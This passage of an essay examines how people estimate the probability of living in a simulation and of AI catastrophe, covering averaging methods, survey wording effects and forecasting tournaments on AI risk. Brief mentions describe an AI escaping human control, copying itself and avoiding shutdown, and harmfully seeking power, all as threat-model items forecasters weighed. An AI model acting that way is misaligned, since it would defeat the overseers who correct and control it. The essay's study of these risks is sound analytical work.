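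The essay won a third prize of $25,000 in a contest for work that might change Open Philanthropy's views on AI. Schukraft (2023) noted in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges didn't endorse every conclusion in the winning entries.

### Which average?

Bates's 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it for two probabilities, one converts each into odds, multiplies the odds, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability. For the two urns, the odds of red are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and the result is 9.1%. Someone who took 9.1% as the chance of red and sold tickets for 9.1 cents that paid $1 on red would lose about 16 cents per ticket on average.

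The arithmetic mean of Bates's simulated estimates is about 9.7%, six times his headline figure of 1.6%. His published results alone show that 1.6% is too low as an average risk. If 5% of the estimates are 50% or higher, they contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean.

When the steps are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, so calculating it doesn't require a simulation. Bates later multiplied the ordinary mean answers to the six steps and got 9.7%. The table's figure of 18.7% is higher because he averaged odds at each step there too, which gives more weight to answers close to 100%. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from his choice of averages, not from any general tendency of uncertainty to lower risk.

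Bates borrowed an illustration from Alexander to explain why means can mislead. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The mean is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone. The mean misleads here because it is a number of civilizations, and having billions in one case can't make up for having none in the other. A chain for a single catastrophe, however, gives a probability. If the coin decided between certain catastrophe and complete safety, the mean and the risk would both be 50%.

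When readers raised this objection, Bates replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for combining forecasts. Some evidence suggests that it does well when several people forecast the same event. But most of his simulated estimates combine answers from different people, and he interprets them as worlds we might live in. Getting a probability from a list of possible worlds requires the ordinary mean.

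He also replied that the spread matters more than any average. He compared it to buying a house in a neighborhood where an electrician called Smith wired one house in five. Smith's houses each have a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and the others have a 1% chance. The average risk is 10.8%, but no house has that risk. A buyer should find out who did the wiring, then replace it or stop worrying. This is a good argument for research into which kind of world we live in. Until the buyer finds out, though, an insurer would have to charge for a 10.8% risk.

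The survey also probably did not measure a spread of possible worlds. Bates asked each person for a single number per step, so the spread comes from disagreement between people. If all 42 had answered 50% for a step, the simulation would have treated that step's probability as known to be 50%, even if each person had meant that it was equally likely to be 1% or 99%.

The headline figure also depends heavily on a few low answers. After a reader asked about outliers, Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each step, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

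The choice of average matters even more for Roko's basilisk. The illustrative estimates for an undecided and a skeptical person were 1 in 12,500 and 1 in 125 million. Someone who gives each view a 50% chance of being right should have a credence of about 1 in 25,000, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is about 1 in 1.25 million, fifty times lower.

### Steps that share a cause

The simulations also assume that the steps are independent, which affects the mean as well as the spread. In the three-step example, suppose that one unknown fact determines all three probabilities, so that they are always equal. Each still has the same range, but a high value for one now means a high value for all:

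| | Independent steps | Steps that are always equal |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the product | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mean of the product | 1.0% | 7.2% |
| Chance that the product is above 10% | 2.1% | 16.7% |

The median doesn't change, but the mean is about seven times as high. A shared cause makes it fairly common for all three values to be high together, which rarely happens with independent draws.

Bates acknowledges that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In his example, people might first achieve AGI by simulating a human brain, which might also make it easier to give the AGI human values. The probability of inventing AGI and the difficulty of making it safe would then be correlated, so drawing their values separately would be wrong. He thinks a better statistician could solve this problem.

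In reply to readers, he multiplied each respondent's own six answers together instead of mixing answers from different people. The mean was then 17.3%, compared with 9.7% in the simulations. (Some answers were missing, so the two figures aren't perfectly comparable.) The geometric mean rose less, from 1.6% to 2.3%. The effect is much the same for Carlsmith and the nine reviewers who gave numbers for all his premises. The products of their own answers have a mean of 10.6%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the mean to 5.6%.

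Bates thought that correlation might have roughly halved his result, which he didn't consider a fatal problem when the uncertainty covers a factor of ten or more. He also found that most of the correlation involved the step about safe systems being harder to build, and that merging some steps barely changed the geometric mean. But for the ordinary mean, the difference between 9.7% and 17.3% is large enough to almost cancel the reduction from the original 18.7%.

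Some of this correlation may not reflect how the world works. Some people may give low answers to every step because they are generally optimistic, and mixing the answers would remove that bias. But it would also remove the connections between answers that come from a consistent picture of AI. Averaging Kokotajlo's and Garfinkel's answers one premise at a time removed those connections.

### Hidden steps and several causes

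*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes chains for hiding some of the assumptions behind each step. In its example, there is a 30% chance that building AGI is feasible and an 80% chance that someone builds it if so, which gives 24%. But whether anyone builds it also depends on whether people have an incentive. If there is a 60% chance of an incentive, and the chance that someone builds a feasible AGI is 90% with an incentive and 5% without, the answer is:

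0.3 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 16.8%

The two-step chain would have given the same answer if its second number had been 56%, the average over the cases with and without an incentive. Leaving out the incentive is therefore mathematically valid, but it makes it easy to choose 80% while imagining only the case where people want AGI.

The essay replaces the chain with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which claims affect the probabilities of others. The network has eleven claims, and a single claim can affect several others. For example, a workable design for AGI makes it possible for the AGI to have the wrong goals, to escape human control and to have enough power for a catastrophe. For each year, the computer draws the input probabilities 10,000 times. The mean risk of catastrophe is 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100.

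The author points out that the 2070 figure is very close to Bates's 1.6%, but only Bates's figure assumes that someone has built AGI. Under that assumption, the network gives 5.32% by 2070 and 11.22% by 2100.

Some of the network's inputs are also questionable. It gives a 65% chance that AGI will be affordable by 2070 and a 65% chance that a workable design will exist by then, and treats these as independent, so the chance of both is only 42%. But the second figure is based on Carlsmith's 65%, which already covered affordability, so the network seems to count the same doubt twice. The author, who isn't an AI expert, describes many of the other numbers as placeholders.

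Chains can also miss repeated chances for the same disaster. Bates notes that his model assumes only one AGI, although containing the first wouldn't guarantee that people could contain the next. If there were ten, each with an independent 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 15%. He suspects that his respondents already had in mind whichever AGI came closest to disaster, in which case their answers partly account for the added risk.

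Some readers objected that any chain of this kind makes catastrophe look unlikely, because every step has to happen. Bates replied that Carlsmith's was the only published model he had found with a probability for every step, and that people who think catastrophe could happen in many ways should publish their own. Drawing from ranges can't account for those other ways, because every simulation uses the same steps.

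## What people answer, and how the question changes the answer

Most people who give a probability of being simulated do so because someone asked them for a number, without working through a formula or a chain of steps. Their answers range from practically zero to near certainty. Survey experiments on other subjects show that the form of a question can greatly change the answers.

### The panel at the 2016 Asimov debate

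In 2016 the American Museum of Natural History in New York held a public debate on whether the universe is a simulation. At the end the moderator, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, asked each of the five panelists how likely they thought it was. "Ten percent chance? Twenty percent?" he prompted, and told them to give just a number. They answered in this order, according to the transcript in the American Museum of Natural History's *2016 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2016):

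| Panelist | Field | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zohreh Davoudi | Nuclear physics | Declined |
| Max Tegmark | Cosmology | 17% |
| James Gates | Theoretical physics | 1% |
| Lisa Randall | Theoretical physics | "Effectively zero" |
| David Chalmers | Philosophy | 42% |

After them, Tyson said that the likelihood "may be very high", but gave no number. Moskowitz (2016), in Scientific American's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, reported that Tyson put the odds at 50-50. Tyson reasoned that some being might be as far above us in intelligence as we are above chimpanzees, and said he could easily imagine such a being creating our world for its own entertainment. This makes a simulator easier to imagine, but gives little evidence about the number of simulations anyone runs, which Bostrom's formula requires.

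Tegmark had argued against Bostrom earlier in the evening. He said that if the argument convinces us that we are simulated, we can repeat it inside the simulation and conclude that we are in a simulation within a simulation, and so on without end. He traced the mistake to our not knowing the physics of the simulators' universe, which is also the problem in the objection that Chalmers quotes. Randall said that the argument lacked well-defined probabilities, and she saw no reason why a more advanced species would want to simulate us. Rejecting an argument doesn't determine what credence to have in its conclusion, so Tegmark and Randall could both find this one faulty and still give different probabilities, 17% for Tegmark and practically zero for Randall.

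Gates had found error-correcting codes, the kind web browsers depend on, in equations he was studying. He said this meant he could no longer call people like Tegmark crazy, but he still put the probability that we are simulated at only 1%. He pointed out that nobody yet knew whether those equations described our universe.

Davoudi, who declined to answer, had proposed a way to look for evidence of a simulation. Simulators with limited computing power might have to represent space as a grid of separate points, as physicists do in their own simulations, and this could affect the cosmic rays that reach the Earth. Scientific American reported that telescopes had seen no sign of such a grid by 2020. Finding one wouldn't settle the question, because base reality could have a grid too.

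Chalmers may have been joking when he said 42%. The audience laughed, and he had earlier quipped that we are "at level 42" of Tegmark's endless series. In Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, 42 is the answer to life, the universe and everything. His later figure of at least 25% or so, in *Reality+*, is therefore weak evidence that he changed his mind. Randall kept to her view. When a journalist asked her a year later whether a mix-up at the Oscars had made her reconsider, she replied that there was no reason to believe we live in a simulation, GE reported.

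The panelists also had to answer aloud, one after another, just after Tyson had suggested 10% and 20%. Tegmark gave the first number, 17%. Nobody can tell whether Tyson's suggestions influenced him, but people's estimates often move toward a number they have just heard, which psychologists call anchoring.

### Readers of LessWrong

The longest series of answers comes from the census that LessWrong's users run in some years. The table shows the probabilities they gave for our living in a simulation. A quarter of the answers are at or below the lower quartile, and a quarter are at or above the upper one. The first row comes from *2011 Survey Results*.

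| Census | People who took it | People who answered this question | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | Not stated | 0.23% | 5% | 33% | 19% |
| 2023 | 558 | 442 | 2% | 10% | 40% | 23.4% |
| 2024 | 279 | 219 | 2% | 15% | 40% | 25.8% |

Another census opened in late 2025, but the 2024 figures seem to be the latest available. The organizer planned to close the new census in January 2026 and analyze the answers later that month, according to *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025).

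The mean is well above the median every time because many people give answers close to zero, while a minority give very high ones. Ten people who answered 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90% would have the same quartiles, median and mean as the 2024 respondents. If the person who answered 90% had answered 50% instead, the mean would fall from 25.8% to 21.8%, and the median would stay at 15%. The median better describes a typical respondent, while the mean is the credence of someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to have the right answer.

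A yes-or-no question would give a third result. If these ten people said "yes" only when their credence was above 50%, two would, and a newspaper could report that 20% of people believe we live in a simulation. Three of the other eight give it at least a 20% chance, so it would be wrong to report that eight in ten are sure we don't.

The rise from 2023 to 2024 is small enough to be chance, given how widely the answers vary. The rise since 2011 is probably too large for that, but it needn't mean that anyone changed their mind, because different people took the census. The lower quartile for 2011 is unreliable. Some people wrote numbers such as .01, and the organizer didn't know whether they meant 1% or 0.01%. Anyone who wrote 0.2 to mean 20% would have counted as 0.2%. The 2024 census checked for this by asking for the probability that a fair coin comes up heads. Of the 261 people who answered,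 255 put 50, four put 0.5, and two put numbers just below 50.

The respondents are a highly selected group. In 2024 about 92% were male at birth, 78% were atheists, and more than half worked or studied in computing. They read a website where people often discuss the simulation argument, and they chose to fill in a long questionnaire. A reader who analyzed the 2011 data found that people more involved in the community gave slightly higher probabilities of being simulated, but the difference could easily have been chance. The analysis measured involvement by combining people's years in the community, their reading of its core essays and their scores on the site.

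Each census also asked people a factual question and then how confident they were of being close to the right answer:

| Census | Question | Average confidence | Share who were close enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | When did Newton publish his *Principia*? | 34.3% | 41.9% |
| 2023 | How heavy was the Mars rover Opportunity? | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| 2024 | How many rail stations does Tokyo have? | 19.7% | 0% |

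The respondents were underconfident about Newton and overconfident about the other two. These are only three questions, and everyone faced the same difficulty on each (the 2024 organizer thought the one about Tokyo was badly chosen), so the results don't show how well calibrated the group is in general. But in 2011, people who gave themselves more than a 50% chance of being right about Newton were well calibrated. Among people who gave themselves less than 50%, confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, and 16.7% of those who answered 0% were right. Most answers to the simulation question are also below 50%.

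### What the public thinks

No polling organization seems to have put the simulation question to a representative sample of any country. News sites have polled their own readers, as Chamot did in *Poll* for Space.com. But only people who visit a site about space, open an article about simulations and care enough to vote are counted in such a poll, so even a million votes wouldn't show what the public thinks.

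A representative sample would solve only part of the problem. Most people have probably never considered how likely they are to be simulated, so many would have to make up a number on the spot, and such numbers depend heavily on how the pollster asks.

### Percentages or "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity will go extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the institute first gave examples of low-probability events and then asked for the answer in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

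Neither figure looks like a settled belief. If the risk stayed constant, a 5% chance by 2100 would give humanity an expected future of only about 1,500 years. A chance of 1 in 15 million would give it more than a billion years, although a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. One could defend the higher figure by saying that new technologies have made this century unusually dangerous, but then the lower one is far too low.

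One possible explanation is that a percentage scale leads people to choose whole numbers from 1 to 99. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest of these. With "1 in X", they can go lower by adding zeros. But the examples could also have lowered the answers by making people think about very rare events. The institute changed the format and the examples together, so its result doesn't show how much each contributed. Separating the two effects would take four groups, with percentages or "1 in X", each with and without the examples.

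In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute, speaking personally, said that the size of the effect had surprised its staff. The employee thought the effect was probably smaller among the experts in the institute's forecasting tournament, because most of them already held well-thought-out views on the subject. This is plausible, but the follow-up survey tested only the public.

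The format probably matters less for LessWrong's answers about simulations, because its users are willing to write very small percentages. In 2024 their median probability that some religion is true was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so those who gave 1% or 2% to being simulated could have gone much lower. Even if a "1 in X" format had lowered every answer in the bottom quarter to nearly zero, the mean would have fallen by at most half a percentage point, and the median wouldn't have changed. But the format could still have affected answers in the middle, which the census didn't test.

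The answer format would matter a great deal in a survey about being punished by a future AI. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 125 million can't say so in whole percentages, and rounding up to 1% would overstate it by a factor of more than a million.

### Adding a detail

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of rating a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts. It is easiest to make when the extra detail makes a better story. Tversky and Kahneman tested for it among professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States was to suspend diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union in 1983, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the United States would suspend relations. The average answer (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion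 gave the second group a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

The organizer of the 2024 LessWrong census tried something similar with two policies of Donald Trump, who had just won the presidential election. People born on odd and even days of the month received different questions:

| Event | Mean | Median | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | 36.4% | 30% | 102 |
| Cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency | 23.1% | 20% | 101 |
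| Both | 25.9% | 20% | 121 |

The mean for both events is 2.8 percentage points higher than the mean for the cuts alone, but this doesn't establish that the respondents committed the conjunction fallacy here. Their answers varied so much that chance would produce a gap of this size more than a quarter of the time, and the medians are equal. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap also doesn't show that any particular person committed the fallacy.

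People seem to have hardly lowered their estimates to allow for the second event. If the two events had been independent, the probability of both would have been 0.364 × 0.231, or about 8%. For it to be anywhere near 23%, the tariffs would have to be almost certain if the cuts happened. Some connection is reasonable, since both events depended on whether the same president carried out his plans, but it is hard to believe the connection was that strong.

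The organizer also looked at respondents who had read all or nearly all of Yudkowsky's core essays, which discuss the fallacy by name. Their mean for both events was 19.1%, below the 22.7% for the cuts alone. The fallacy reappeared among those who had been in the community for more than five years, with means of 22.2% for both events and 17.1% for the cuts alone. These groups had only 38 to 59 people for each question, and the organizer described the whole exercise as a fishing expedition, so the results give little reason to think that reading the essays prevents the fallacy.

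Surveys about simulations or future AIs could run into the same problem. "A future AI will punish people who didn't help create it, because it wants to have existed sooner" is less probable than the same claim without the reason, but the reason may make it more convincing. A chain estimate partly protects against this, because people must give a separate probability that the AI has that motive.

The 2024 census also tested whether people valued things consistently. It asked what a LessWrong subscription would be worth to them in dollars, what they would pay for five extra IQ points, how many IQ points they would give up to keep using AI chatbots, and how LessWrong compared in value with the chatbots. The last three answers imply a dollar value for LessWrong, which the organizer compared with each person's stated value. Seventy-three people answered all four questions. The two values differed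 by a factor of 33 for the median person and by a third for the most consistent person.

Part of this gap comes from how the questions were written. They used different time periods, and someone can reasonably value a first IQ point more than a fifth. The organizer tried again the following year with consistent wording, as explained in the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*. But a gap this large is a problem for measuring credences through betting, which assumes people know roughly what a ticket is worth to them.

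### Listing the possibilities

People's answers also depend on how fully the question spells out a possibility. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked one group for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes. The average answer was 58%. Other people gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which adds up to 73% for the same deaths.

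Tversky and Koehler explained this unpacking effect by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person. If s(A) is the support for a claim and s(B) the support for its alternative, then:

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Breaking a description into its parts tends to increase its total support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others more vivid. Suppose "we are in a simulation" has a support of 1 for someone and "we are not" has a support of 4, so they give a probability of 1/5, or 20%. If the question mentioned simulations by our descendants, by aliens and by AI systems, support for "we are in a simulation" might rise to 2, and their answer would be 2/6, or 33%. If the question instead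 listed reasons why there might be no simulations, as Chalmers does with his sim blockers, support for "we are not" might double to 8, and their answer would be 1/9, or 11%.

Asking people for the opposite probability as well doesn't reveal the problem. With only two descriptions, the formula makes the two probabilities add up to 100%, and Tversky and Koehler found that people's answers usually do. A person can therefore seem consistent under each wording and still give 11% in one questionnaire and 33% in another.

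Naming more routes to an event tends to raise people's estimates of its probability, whereas requiring more steps can lower them through the multiple-stage fallacy. Both effects can also occur together. Kaufman unpacked the ways cryonics could fail into many categories of "other" problems, which lowered his first estimate of success.

Listing specific possibilities in a question can make the answers more accurate. More than nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes, and people who estimated individual natural causes came closer to that figure than people who estimated natural causes as a whole. We can check which wording works better for causes of death because the answer is known, but nobody can look up the probability of being simulated. The fairest approach may be to list the main possibilities on both sides, though someone still has to decide which ones to include.

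### Fifty percent as "no idea"

In everyday speech, "fifty-fifty" can mean that two outcomes are equally likely, or just "who knows?" Surveys that ask for probabilities often get suspiciously many answers of exactly 50%. In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many of these answers mean "who knows?"

People who answer 50% because they have no idea can raise an average considerably. Suppose a fifth of respondents to the 2024 simulation question had done this. Their answers would account for 10 of the 25.8 percentage points in the mean, and everyone else's average would be just under 20%.

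Alexander and Kipping both treat 50% as a reasonable starting point for someone with no reason to favor either of two outcomes, so for them the two meanings are nearly the same. But someone who says 50% whenever they have no idea will soon contradict themselves, as with the letter in one of three drawers.

People can also say "no idea" by leaving the question blank. In 2023, at least 71 people answered another probability question on the census but skipped the one about simulations, and in 2024 at least 27 did. Some may have thought that no number was appropriate, or that the question made no sense. The published averages exclude them but include anyone who wrote 50% to mean "no idea". A survey could separate these groups by offering "I don't know" as an answer, or by asking people who put 50% what they meant.

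### Catching joke answers

Some people will say yes to almost anything, as a joke or because they misread the question. Bloggers often call their share of the sample "Lizardman's Constant", after an essay in which Scott Alexander put it at 4%. The name refers to a poll in which about 4% of Americans said that shape-shifting lizard people control the world. The census organizers estimate this share by including a claim that practically nobody believes.

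In 2023, the control question was how likely it is that Barack Obama is secretly a hippopotamus. Of the 513 people who answered, two said about 100% and one said 69.42%. Those three answers account for more than half of the mean, which was 0.9%. In 2024, the control question was how likely it is that the Earth is flat. Only four of the 246 people who answered gave a probability above 1%, and the highest was 4.2%.

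Joke answers can't explain much of the 23% to 26% that respondents give on average to being simulated. Even if one person in a hundred had put 100% as a joke, that would have raised the mean by no more than one percentage point and hardly affected the median. Joke answers are a much bigger problem when few people hold a belief, as with the 5.1% who called Roko's argument correct in the 2016 survey. *Did People Really Drink Bleach to Prevent COVID-19?* (Litman and colleagues, 2020) examined reports that some Americans had swallowed household cleaners to protect themselves from the virus. It found that 80% to 90% of these reports came from people who also failed basic checks, for example by agreeing with claims that could not be true. After excluding careless and joking respondents, it found no evidence that anyone had swallowed cleaners for this reason.

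A control question identifies only the people who joke in answering that question. Someone could answer sensibly about hippopotamuses and still write 42% for simulations because they like the number. Asking people directly whether they were honest doesn't help either. The 2024 census ended with a question about whether respondents had answered honestly and accurately, and all 258 people who replied said yes.

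## Why forecasters who share evidence still disagree

Wording explains only some of the differences between people's answers. When researchers gave well-informed people the same questions and arguments about AI, and weeks or months to discuss them, the participants' estimates hardly changed.

Such disagreement is surprising in theory. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior, reason perfectly by Bayes' theorem and know each other's credences (and know that the other knows, and so on), their credences must be equal. So if two people still disagree after a full discussion, they had different priors, at least one of them isn't reasoning perfectly, or they don't trust each other to reason perfectly.

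### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They forecast alone at first and later in teams that mixed the two groups. The institute paid them for taking part and for accuracy, and rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

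Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the money if it happened. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. They proposed also scoring people on how well they predict one another's judgments. This gives participants a reason to listen to the other side, but it also rewards them for correctly predicting a mistake that many others make.

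*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a tournament in which the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as much. The paper reports large disagreements and "minimal convergence" over the course of the tournament.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes continued disagreement as puzzling if the participants had reasoned as Bayes' theorem requires. It is less puzzling if they looked for evidence that supported what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where nobody could soon prove them wrong.

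### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject, the danger from AI. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a group of 11 people who were skeptical of the danger and a group of 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts suggested by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

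Over eight weeks they read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The table gives each group's median answers.

| | Skeptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, first answer | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final answer | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
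| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't what had changed their minds. The final estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160.

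The institute thinks low effort and misunderstanding are unlikely explanations, since everyone spent at least 25 hours on the project and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. A reader of the results questioned how good the summaries were, because the skeptics' summary of the concerned view left out that group's opening point, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. This omission is serious because it makes the concerned group appear to claim that disaster requires many steps, when they claimed that it could happen in many ways.

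### Why new evidence may not close the gap

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions answerable by 2030 whose answers would most change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the institute expected one of the top cruxes to narrow the gap by about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or roughly 5%.

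One reason the figure is so low is that people can't expect evidence to move them in a particular direction. Suppose a concerned forecaster has a 20% credence in catastrophe and thinks there is a 60% chance that testers will find these abilities. Her credence would rise to 26% if they did and fall to 11% if they didn't. The average is 0.6 × 26% + 0.4 × 11% = 20%, the same as her current credence. If the average were lower, she should already have lowered her credence. So, on average, a crux should bring two people's credences closer mainly when they disagree about how it will turn out.

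Evidence can move two people's probabilities further apart even when they agree completely about what it means. Under Bayes' theorem, both people multiply their odds by the same Bayes factor, so if one person's odds are 200 times the other's, they stay 200 times as high. The next table starts from the two groups' final answers and shows how they would change if both groups learned something that is more likely, or less likely, if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

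| What both people learn | Skeptic | Concerned person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| Evidence 10 times less likely if catastrophe is coming | 0.012% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| Evidence 10 times more likely | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| Evidence 100 times more likely | 11% | 96% | 85 |
| Evidence 1,000 times more likely | 55% | 99.6% | 45 |

Reassuring evidence quickly narrows the gap between the two forecasters' estimates. Alarming evidence makes both forecasters more worried at every stage, but it widens the gap to more than four times its original size before starting to narrow it. Someone who saw only that the gap had grown might wrongly conclude that one forecaster was ignoring the evidence.

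The two groups also disagreed about which evidence matters. The skeptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems harmfully seeking power, while the concerned group's were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Progress in many AI abilities and AI's effect on the economy over the next few years weren't strong cruxes for either group, though people often argue about them.

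### Different pictures of how the world changes

Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The skeptics thought that AI would take much longer to far surpass humans in every field, that fewer systems would develop goals leading to extinction, that killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and that society would respond better to the danger. Similarly, in their answers to Carlsmith's premises, the superforecasters were less worried than he was only about the later steps.

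The institute traces some of the disagreement to different starting points. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. Both groups reasoned from past cases, but their estimates depended on which cases they chose, just as an estimate of one person's chance of living to 80 depends on which group of people they are compared with.

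The slow-change assumption may explain the 405-year gap in the first table between the two dates for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future. The median skeptic expected AI to surpass humans at most mental work by 2100 but not to displace them until centuries later. Some skeptics said that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would always require people. The institute says it still can't fully explain this delay.

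The groups were much closer over 1,000 years, at 30% and 40%, so part of their disagreement may be about when disaster will happen rather than whether it will. But that question also covered less extreme outcomes, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, so the answers don't show how much closer the groups became because of the longer period and how much because of the broader outcomes.

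The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics thought were of little use for forecasting. One reader suggested that this follows from the positions themselves, since a skeptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, whereas someone who expects a break with the past has to explain why it will occur. Another reader agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned group's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He thought it was a strong sign that such an argument isn't good enough if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. He also suspected that people who work on AI safety have more reason to be biased, since they may be among the most important people in history if they are right.

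There may be social reasons too. For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI. Forecasters can reasonably treat a well-informed colleague's change of mind as evidence. But agreement among eleven people who are all watching one another is weaker evidence than agreement among eleven who reached the same view separately.

### Who gets asked

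The institute chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how far apart experts in general are. AI researchers chosen in other ways give quite different answers.

The newest large survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has run the series since 2016. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Respondents gave a median chance of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median in the 2023 survey was 5%.

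The median's doubling from 5% to 10% overstates how much researchers' answers changed. When many people choose round numbers, a few changed answers can move the median from one to the next. Across the three versions of the question in the new survey, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached 10%. The mean, which was 16.2% in 2023, rose much less.

AI Impacts invited everyone it could find who had published at any of six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The researchers' answers also depended heavily on wording. They gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2098.

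People who work on AI safety are more worried. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a meeting on the subject. Their median estimate of the probability that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The AI researchers gave a lower median, even with no deadline.

Some of the disagreement could come from differences in knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Learning those ideas might make people more worried. But worried people are also more likely to learn them, and this alone could produce a large difference in worry between people who know the ideas and people who don't.

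Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI researchers put the risk at 40% and the other 800 put it at 5%. Half of the first group and one in twenty of the second go into safety research. The safety field then has 100 people from the first group and 40 from the second, so its average estimate is 30%, while the average outside it is about 9%, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

Self-selection can be even stronger among people who attend an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, attendees' average answer to a question adapted from the AI researchers' survey was 50.5%. The wording and answer format differed slightly, and AI had advanced since the researchers answered, but people who weren't already interested in the danger probably didn't attend.

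### Can a track record settle it?

If argument can't settle the disagreement, one could check which group has made better forecasts. In 2025 the institute did this for the tournament, using 38 of its 172 questions whose answers were now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned in 2022 to what AI went on to achieve:

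| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test covering many school and university subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

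Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results share a cause, which is that AI in general improved faster than people expected. Treated as a single observation, they favor the experts' forecasts by about 3 to 1, the typical ratio between the two columns in one row. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that is valid only if the results are independent.

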